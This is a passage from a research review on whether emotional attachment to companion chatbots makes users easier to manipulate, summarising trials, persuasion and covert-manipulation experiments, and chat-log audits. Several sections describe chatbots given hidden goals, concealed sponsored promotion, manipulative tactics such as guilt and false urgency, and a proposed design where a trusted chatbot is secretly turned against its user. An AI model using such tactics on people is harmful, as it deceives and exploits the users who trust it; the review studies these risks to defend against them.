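There is also little evidence that anyone can identify the susceptible few in advance. Barker's review found that psychological tests had mostly failed to show that converts were abnormally weak, although some clinicians disputed those results. The research on romance scams similarly did not clearly show that loneliness predicts who is susceptible. People's relationships outside the group have been a better predictor.

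### Why people leave

Lofland and Stark describe a newly married student who was drawn to the group while his wife grew embarrassed by it. One night, before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. His marriage led him to leave months before he lost his belief, just as friendship had led others to act before they were convinced.

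Galanter similarly found that workshop guests who stayed for a long time but declined to join had stronger ties to people outside the group than those who joined.

Ties inside a group, by contrast, help keep members in it. Everton reports that in a group Stark and Bainbridge studied, which believed the world was about to end, only 14% of the leaders' close relatives left, compared with 25% of their more distant relatives and two-thirds of members with no relatives in the group. Status could also explain the difference, since the leaders' relatives may have had more of it to lose. But a later study of voluntary organisations also found that they lost members fastest among people with fewer ties inside and more outside.

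Ties to people outside the group do not always help a convert resist it. One convert, a soldier in Oklahoma, wrote to his family about his new faith, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He was deeply hurt, but then used the doctrine to interpret her rejection as a way to share in the suffering of Jesus, and so as a sign that he was right. Jean Booth reacted somewhat similarly, though without any doctrine, when she began to avoid the friends who called Donnie a scammer.

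Barker found that members whose parents had them kidnapped to get them out of the movement often went back more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Most of them would probably have left on their own within a couple of years.

Barker was useful to some members because she was neither a believer nor an enemy. They could discuss things with her that they could not raise with outsiders, whom they thought satanic, or with fellow members, who might report their doubts to the leaders. She also helped parents and children who no longer understood each other start talking again.

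## Trials that measure how attachment to a chatbot grows

Researchers can randomly assign people to a friendlier or a more distant chatbot and measure the bond that forms, which they could not ethically do with romance scammers or cults. Several teams have run such trials for three or four weeks at a time. These trials are the best evidence on how a bond forms, the first step in this route to manipulation, and they give some idea of what strengthens it.

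### Adjusting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

In the largest trial, Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how relationship-seeking a chatbot was while changing as little else as possible. They didn't use the system prompt for this because users can persuade a chatbot to depart from its prompt. In simulations where users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

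So they used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. It marks a direction among the possible activations, in this case from distant to intimate. The researchers found it using about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a formal one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more probable and the formal ones less so, and subtracting it did the reverse. During a conversation, the software replaces the activations *h* at one middle layer with

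*h* + λ × *v*,

where *v* is the vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot showed emotion, claimed to have lived through things and confided in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as its developer, Meta, had trained it to. Simulated users who asked a steered model to change its style moved it by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector also made the chatbot more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose steadily from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People who got a warm chatbot therefore also got a more sycophantic one, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

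Of the 2,028 British adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each talked to a chatbot at one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or debated government policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two groups, so comparisons between them are less reliable.

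### What changed over four weeks

Once a week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about the chatbot. The table gives the average difference in ratings between people with a warm chatbot (λ above zero) and people with a cold one (λ below zero).

| Measure | What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.3 |
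| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems between sessions; using its information or advice | 2.7 |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

These effects are modest, and the researchers measured them against chatbots they had made unusually distant. But they assigned participants at random, so loneliness or a trusting temperament cannot explain the effects. A chatbot's behavior can strengthen ordinary adults' bond with it within a month.

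The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month. Part of the gap probably comes from the question used to measure reliance, since a policy debate offers little advice to act on. Comfort with self-disclosure was high whatever the chatbot was like, averaging 68 points. An attacker who only wants a record of someone's troubles may therefore not need a warm chatbot.

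Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot's displays of feeling seem to have put people off. A hijacker who made a companion much more affectionate might therefore weaken the bond he hoped to use. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched λ = 0.28, already fairly close to the peak. By a rough calculation from their figures, the median would reach 0.5 in about seven months if the trend continued. But the trial tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and it may differ for other models.

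Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in this trial they diverged. People found warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also felt less understood over time. Yet separation distress rose by about two points a week. It rose slightly faster with warm chatbots, though that difference was barely statistically significant.

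Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and some easy work at £12 an hour. Losing the work might explain part of the general rise, but it cannot explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder, because everyone's pay stopped.

After a month with a warm chatbot, people rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than after a month with a cold one. Gausen summarised the result by saying that people "actually sought more AI companionship" while enjoying it less, but the 5.8-point difference is in what they said they would do. A single session made no detectable difference a month later.

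The researchers also tested attachment by telling participants that the servers would shut down and offering them a chance to say goodbye, for no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% did so. The odds were about half as high after a single session, which implies a rate of roughly 28%, so much of this may have been politeness. People who said goodbye reported far more separation distress than those who left at once (66 points against 36). But on average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. The one behavioural measure therefore supports an effect of repeated contact more than an effect of warmth.

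Participants clearly noticed the chatbots' memory, but it mostly had no effect on the bond. This is surprising because continuity is thought to help make a relationship close. A month may be too short for shared history to matter much, and even without memory, warm chatbots seemed more personalised to participants than cold ones.

Participants also placed warm chatbots 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. A month of conversation made them somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, by 5 points on a measure that included whether an AI feels pain when someone insults it. Most still doubted it, but this small shift matters because a companion chatbot can't manipulate users by claiming to suffer unless they think it could be true.

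### One extra case for every 23 people

Kirk and colleagues then estimated, for each participant, whether liking for the chatbot and separation distress were rising or falling over the month. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without growing more distressed at parting from it. The remaining 23% liked it less but grew more distressed, a pattern the researchers call dependency formation.

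They expressed the effect of warm chatbots as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected than would have been otherwise:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Combined with the reported odds ratio, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern, against 21% of people with a cold one. Most of those who showed it with a warm chatbot would presumably have shown it with a cold one too. When the researchers compared warm chatbots and emotional topics with cold chatbots and political topics, about one more person showed the pattern for every 11, or roughly 27% against 18%. The combination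 of warmth and emotional topics is closer to what a companion app offers.

"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a person whose sadness rose slightly while their enjoyment fell slightly counted as a case. Separation distress was also measured with a single question, which each person answered four times. The test behind the figure of 23 covered only one direction of effect (p = 0.025), and an ordinary two-sided test would put the result right at the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the combination is stronger (p = 0.002).

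In the trial, warm chatbots lifted people's mood for a while after each conversation, but on average they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection over the month.

### Voices, topics and time spent

An earlier trial gives less reason to think that an expressive chatbot creates a stronger bond. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and either chose their own topics or followed either personal or impersonal daily prompts.

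At the end of the trial, people who used the engaging voice were slightly less emotionally dependent than people who typed, by 0.11 on a five-point scale of distress at separation and felt need for the chatbot. This result is hard to interpret because it adjusts for how long people used the chatbot. The engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with greater dependence. If a pleasant voice creates dependence by getting people to talk longer, the adjustment removes that effect. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT, which gave more empathetic replies than either voice, so the trial did not compare a warm voice with a cold text chatbot.

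In one trial, personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than conversations on topics the user chose, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that personal topics increased reliance. The trials used different comparison topics and different questions, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, intimate subjects may not always strengthen the bond.

Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, as were people who had used companion apps before. If trust and dependence usually come together, an attacker would benefit from both. But the researchers present these associations as hypotheses, and they measured trust only at the end, when dependence could already have increased it. Dependence was also low, averaging 1.45 after the first week on a scale that starts at 1.

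### Three weeks of agreement

Flattery alone can make people feel closer to a chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal decisions with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the main difference was whether the chatbot took the user's side.

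People who used the sycophantic version felt better understood from the start than people who used the neutral version, and the feeling grew faster. This happened even though the chatbot forgot everything between conversations, which fits the weak effect of memory in the British trial. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with others.

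In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand. These effects were small, but they could weaken the check that friends and relatives provide.

The trial also comes closer than the others to measuring compliance. After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot reported a stronger intention to act on its advice than people who used the neutral one. The researchers had chosen situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as dropping a friend or neglecting sleep. But a sycophantic chatbot mostly recommends what the user already wants to do, so following its advice doesn't require obedience. Users might come to expect that the chatbot's advice will always be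 agreeable, which could help an attacker later, but the trial did not test whether anyone would comply with a request they disliked.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI. In the research on scams and cults, loneliness was also a poor predictor of who was susceptible.

### Contact with other people

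Other studies suggest that people can drift away from human company even when they aren't looking for a companion. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reviews a 28-day study, done with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day. Their preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI support rose by 11.6%. This study had the same length and daily usage time as the OpenAI and MIT trial, so the two may share data and should not count as independent evidence until someone has checked.

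In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they had started again. Most of them had used AI mainly for work. Some said they had asked other people for help instead.

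*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being among Character.AI users, apparently because they had less contact with other people. The study followed users without randomly assigning who used the app, so unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using it. The experiment in which people gave up AI is better evidence of cause, but it measured loneliness among people who mostly wanted help with tasks rather than a bond.

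### Attachment, addiction or reliance

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this attachment or addiction. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue against the idea of ChatGPT addiction because there is too little evidence that using it harms people or stops them from functioning. The British trial partly supports them. Warm chatbots did no measurable damage to health, although nearly a quarter of participants showed "dependency formation". Kirk and colleagues themselves note that severe dependency means pursuing something despite harm, which they did not observe.

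By contrast, UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study that compared 334 Reddit posts with six standard components of behavioural addiction and concluded that some people develop addictive patterns that affect their daily lives. Like the Reddit posts about the Character.AI outage, these posts cannot show how common the problem is.

Much of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that many scales of "AI dependence" borrow symptoms such as craving and withdrawal from research on social media or smartphones, and so may mix emotional and practical dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, cites work that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. But a programmer with a deadline might feel incomplete without ChatGPT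 and have no affection for it. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, sorted 22 empirical studies by the strength of their evidence, placing 16 in a lower group and six in a moderate one. Yan did the sorting alone and does not claim that the search is reproducible.

Bowlby's stricter definition of attachment, as *AI in Psychotherapy* summarises it, requires four things: seeking to be near the other, distress at separation, a feeling of safety, and using the other as a secure base from which to explore. Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation and, loosely, the wish for closeness. They did not test whether people turned to the chatbot when frightened, or whether having it made them bolder in other parts of their lives.

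*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that AI companions provide a safe haven. It cites experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or using a task-based assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Matching a stranger is weak evidence of attachment, though, because people can take comfort from a stranger without being attached to them.

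An attached person also cares about one particular partner and would not accept a substitute. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes studying whether people have trouble adapting when they lose a specific AI relationship, even if an equally capable assistant is available. Some evidence suggests that a new chatbot can soon seem much like the old one. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 users of AI companions talked to a plain, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, their perceptions of it were converging on their perceptions of their own companions. People may warm to any chatbot with practice, and they can perceive two chatbots alike while being more attached to one. But if bonds transfer this easily, an attacker could build a new bond and exploit it without stealing an account. It would also be easier to move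 a user from a compromised companion to a safe one.

Whether users are described as addicted, attached or reliant matters because each word suggests a different route to compliance. If users are addicted, an attacker's best option is to threaten to take the chatbot away. If they are attached, the attacker can also appeal to their trust and their wish to protect it. If they merely rely on it because its answers have been good, they may follow a bad instruction without feeling anything for the chatbot, and making it less warm would not protect them. The trials show a mild felt bond, which is enough for the definition used here, but they do not establish which of the three would move people to act.

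### Requests the trials did not make

None of these trials measured whether a bond makes people obey a harmful request. Some outcomes they measured, such as saying goodbye to a chatbot or intending to use one again, are harmless. The reliance scale counts acting on advice, but it does not distinguish good advice from bad.

Each week in the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants discussed moral dilemmas with their chatbot, as well as whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether to stay in the study. The researchers randomly assigned how warm each chatbot was, so the donations could show whether people give more when a warmer chatbot asks. They have held those results for a separate paper. Even a clear effect on such small charitable donations would not show that a warmer chatbot could get people to hand over an employer's confidential files.

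## Persuasion experiments, and whether warmth or trust adds to the effect

In persuasion experiments, unlike in the month-long trials, the chatbot tries to change what people think or do, but participants have usually talked to it for only a few minutes. These experiments show how much influence an attacker could have over strangers, and any effect of a bond would come on top of that. A few also vary warmth or trust, which hints at what a bond might add.

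### How far a chatbot can move a stranger

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

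The researchers also tried more specific persuasion strategies. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect to 10.6 points. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and swaps personal stories, is probably the strategy closest to how a companion chatbot talks. It was less effective than the bare instruction to be persuasive.

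Personalisation added just 0.43 points on average. But the models had only each person's opinion on the issue, their reasons for it and, in some versions, basic facts such as age and party. A companion chatbot usually has far more information about its user, so this result does little to rule out the danger that such information could be used to manipulate them.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because instructing a Llama model to make things up did not increase its persuasiveness. Ordinary use of chatbots may mislead people less. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, people who researched political issues with a chatbot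 learned roughly as much as people who searched the web.

An attacker would not need one of the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

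So an attacker can shift opinions without the user's affection, mostly by supplying a lot of information. That method suits a debate about housing policy better than a request for a loan, where there are few facts to offer. A bond might matter more when a chatbot has no good argument for its request, but these experiments did not include such requests.

A bond could also help an attacker by keeping people listening. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a paid study would sit through long political conversations full of facts, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ten-minute argument moves anyone who listens to the end by 10 points, and that 2% of ordinary users and 40% of attached users would do so. Average opinion would then move by 0.2 points among ordinary users and 4 points among attached users, even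 though the bond made no one easier to convince.

### Hidden aims and choices about money

Moving a slider has no consequences for participants, so researchers at Google DeepMind added choices about money. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a riskier fund.

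For one group, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics to reach the goal. For another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read cards with arguments slanted in the same direction. Participants then decided whether to give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds or try the supplement. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the organisations and products were fictitious.

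The model outperformed the cards most clearly on investments, where it changed people's beliefs and made them more likely to stake bonus money. On public policy, it changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but had no detectable effect on donations. On health, it had no detectable effect on what people did, and without instructions to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The only kind of request for money that clearly worked therefore offered people a chance of profit, which is closer to the fake trading platform in romance-baiting than to a companion asking for a loan.

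Changes in belief also predicted changes in behaviour poorly. Indian participants were more likely than other participants to commit money on policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less.

The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. But people who talked to the chatbot instructed to manipulate usually changed their beliefs and behaviour no more than those who talked to the other. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to measure how much harm a chatbot does.

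Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change, and attacks on other people or groups with more. These correlations don't establish cause, and the model may have turned to guilt when its arguments were already failing. Guilt may also work differently within a relationship. A stranger who says a refusal would hurt them is easy to ignore, but a companion someone has known for a year may not be. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study.

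A chatbot can also steer real choices without most people noticing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick one to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

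| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

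The detection score is the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Warnings and labels made people somewhat better at spotting the chatbot's promotion, but did not significantly reduce its effect. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap theirs for a dollar, the share of people with a sponsored book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

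The chatbot that concealed its aim produced about half as large an increase over the search page as the one that promoted openly. A hijacker would face the same trade-off between concealment and persuasion, though emotional attachment might ease it if attached users are slower to become suspicious.

But a bond could add little here, as with other easy requests, because 61% of people comply without one. Participants also gave up almost nothing by taking a sponsored book, since they were getting a free book anyway.

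Someone may have to stop seeing a request as wrong before he agrees to it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change such judgments. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then each discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral argument.

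When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other four acts barely changed.

The problem with this comparison is that the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The acts in the neutral conversations started near the middle of the scale, so their ratings would move little for this reason. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out this explanation, but a sample of 53 is small.

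The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader, and the researchers did not report asking participants whether they had noticed one. Judging a fictional manager half a point less harshly is also very different from doing something wrong oneself.

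### Friendly chatbots and feelings of closeness

The most direct test of friendliness found that it could backfire. Yazan had 407 British adults read about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated.

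The assistant gave everyone the same counterarguments and varied only the delivery. The warm version greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. The tailored version explained the arguments in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies. Some participants got both styles, and some got neither.

The plain version of the assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The version with both was nearly as effective as the plain one. Which version people used did not detectably affect what they decided. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget went on to reject it.

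After the conversation, participants rated their emotional trust in the assistant and their trust in its competence. Those with more trust in its competence had moved further away from the experts, while those with more emotional trust had moved less. The statistics do not support the conclusion that an emotional bond protects people from persuasion.

The two kinds of trust were closely correlated (about 0.77), and the analysis estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. The effects were almost equal and opposite (0.196 and −0.200 in standardised units), so someone well above average on both would be predicted to change their mind about as much as the average person. The people who resisted were those whose emotional trust was high compared with their trust in the assistant's competence. Yazan also measured trust after the decision, so the decision may have affected it.

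Greetings and emojis in a single session are a weak test of attachment, because the whole study typically took 12 minutes, which is too short for people to grow attached to a chatbot. In the trials that did measure attachment, warm chatbots talked about their feelings and confided in people over several weeks. Participants rated even Yazan's neutral assistants as fairly warm, so the extra friendliness may have seemed excessive, particularly in a discussion of flood risk.

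Praise such as "Great question" may also sound like a sales technique when it comes from a new acquaintance who is arguing a case, but sincere when it comes from a long-standing companion. Yazan's results suggest that an attacker gains little by making an unfamiliar chatbot more cheerful, but they cannot show what happens when a familiar chatbot makes the request.

Closeness seems to have the opposite effect. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes to a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each combining optimism or pessimism, authority or submissiveness, and emotional or rational argument. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

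Personality made no significant difference to donations overall. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pairs of overlapping circles. Each step closer was associated with €1.00 more in donations, so participants who felt closest would be expected to give €6 more than those who felt most distant.

This is a large difference, but closeness may not have caused it. People rated their closeness after they donated, and those who gave generously may have concluded that they must have felt close to the one who asked. Kind people may also give more and feel closer to others.

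The random assignment gives another reason for doubt. Pessimistic chatbots made people trust them less and think them less competent, yet they raised slightly more money than optimistic ones, though the difference may be due to chance. Lowering trust in this experiment therefore did not reduce donations, although the correlations would suggest that it should.

### A good record followed by bad advice

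Trust can also come from a record of good advice, and someone who hijacked the chatbot would inherit that trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which an assistant built up a good or bad record. The third experiment comes closest to the case of a chatbot that turns against its user.

In that experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The assistant then gave them advice on five of the questions. For the first four, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. For the fifth, the researchers picked the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

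Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. The table gives the share who gave up their correct answer to the fifth question after a conversation with the assistant.

| Assistant's earlier advice | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When students could check the assistant's advice, a good track record made them about three times as likely to follow it when it was wrong. The track record made no significant difference when they could not check the advice, and even an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded nearly half of them.

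Jones and colleagues argue that people mostly start out trusting an assistant and lose trust when they see it make mistakes. The top row of the table suggests that trust can also grow. Both groups of students in that row had received only good advice, but those who knew the advice had been good were much easier to mislead afterwards.

The man in the opening example checked the chatbot's early answers about his debts, which gave him good reason to trust it and could make him more likely to believe a false answer later. He could not check its advice about his brother, so he might never discover that it was bad.

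Students also had trouble telling mistakes from deception. In the first experiment, students whose assistant was always wrong realised that it was often wrong. But they thought the assistant was about as likely to have made errors as to have been told to mislead them. A user who notices bad advice from a hijacked chatbot may assume it is an ordinary fault and keep using the chatbot.

Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in these conversations. This seems to conflict with Yazan's finding that a warm manner, which included praise, made an assistant less persuasive. But Jones and colleagues did not randomise flattery, so Yazan's experiment is better evidence of causation, at least for praise from a stranger.

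These experiments show that an assistant's good track record can raise compliance, but relying on a good record is different from being emotionally attached. In the first experiment the conversations lasted just over a minute on average, and changing a quiz answer carries no risk. The students may have relied on the assistant much as they would on a calculator. Jones and colleagues point out that short studies could underestimate an AI's influence if attachment increases trust over time. Such studies could also overestimate it if people gradually learn when to ignore the advice.

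### The missing experiment

To find out whether a bond makes people easier to steer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to form a bond with a chatbot or not, change the chatbot's aim without telling them, and then measure whether they give up something they value for the chatbot. None of these experiments does all three. The seven-day scam experiment came closest, but it had no comparison group without a bond.

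A workable version might go as follows:

1. The researchers randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral chatbot for a month. Both give equally accurate advice. At the end, the researchers check that people with the warm chatbot are more attached to it.
2. They change the chatbot's hidden instructions so that it now works against the user. Its name, manner and memory stay the same.
3. The chatbot asks for something that most people would refuse, such as handing over a £5 bonus or revealing a code that the researchers are paying them to keep secret.
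4. The researchers count how many people comply, explain everything and return the money.

The request should use the same words for everyone. Otherwise, a difference in compliance might come from the request's warm wording rather than the month before it. A third group could spend the month with a warm chatbot and then get the request from an unfamiliar one that is just as warm. If people complied equally with the familiar and unfamiliar chatbots, the attacker would not need the original relationship.

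Ethics would limit what the chatbot could ask for. Akbulut and colleagues used small sums and fictitious products because they consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm. Jones and colleagues warned students in advance that their study involved some deception and explained it afterwards. A month-long study would need further protections, such as excluding people in crisis, forbidding the chatbot to threaten to leave or claim to suffer, and offering support to anyone upset at losing it. Warning participants in advance would probably make them more suspicious, so they might comply less than people would in real life.

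Suppose that 10% of people comply without a bond and 15% with one. The number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₀(1 − *c*₀)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₀)²,

where *c*₁ is 0.15 and *c*₀ is 0.10. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The result is 682, or about 700 people per group. If a fifth of them dropped out during the month, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,700 for two groups. That is feasible, since the trial by Kirk and colleagues had even more participants.

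This calculation assumes that everyone in one group forms a bond and nobody in the other does. Real differences would be much smaller. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, roughly 25% of people with warm chatbots showed dependency formation, against 21% with cold ones. If only those people were attached enough to comply at the higher rate, overall compliance would be 11.25% in the warm group and 11.05% in the cold group. Detecting that difference would take nearly 400,000 people per group.

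Researchers could avoid this problem by recruiting people who are already attached to a companion. They would randomly assign each person to receive the request from that companion or from an unfamiliar chatbot with the same manner and the same information about the user. Everyone assigned to the companion would already be attached to it, so about 700 people per group could be enough. The companion's makers would have to cooperate, and an ethics board would have to accept that some participants might feel betrayed by a companion they valued before the study.

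Even with this design, researchers could not learn much about the most dangerous requests. If one person in 1,000 would normally comply and an emotional bond doubled that rate, they would need about 23,500 people per group to detect the change.

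## Chat logs and audits of companion apps

Unlike most persuasion experiments, chat logs include people who are deeply attached to a chatbot and talk to it about their own lives. Researchers can use the logs to check whether attachment and harm occur together, but not whether one causes the other.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They used Clio, a tool for finding patterns in conversations that no researcher reads. The analysis had four steps:

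1. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as requests for computer code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 conversations remained, or 7%.
2. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these on seven scales, from "none" to "severe".
3. The same model wrote a short description of how the user and the chatbot had behaved.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers saw only these summaries and the counts.

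Three of the scales measure disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that are not really their own, or get them to act against their values. If a chatbot confirms a user's theory about a government plot, for example, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe. Disempowerment is "actualised" if the conversation contains signs that it happened, such as a user saying they regret sending a message the chatbot wrote. The model checked for such signs only where it had rated the potential moderate or severe.

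The other four scales measure "amplifying factors", which the researchers expected to raise the risk. One is attachment, which is rated severe when users' sense of who they are depends on the chatbot, a much stronger bond than the month-long trials produced. The others are authority projection (treating the chatbot's judgement as superior to one's own), reliance (difficulty functioning without the chatbot) and vulnerability (such as being in a crisis).

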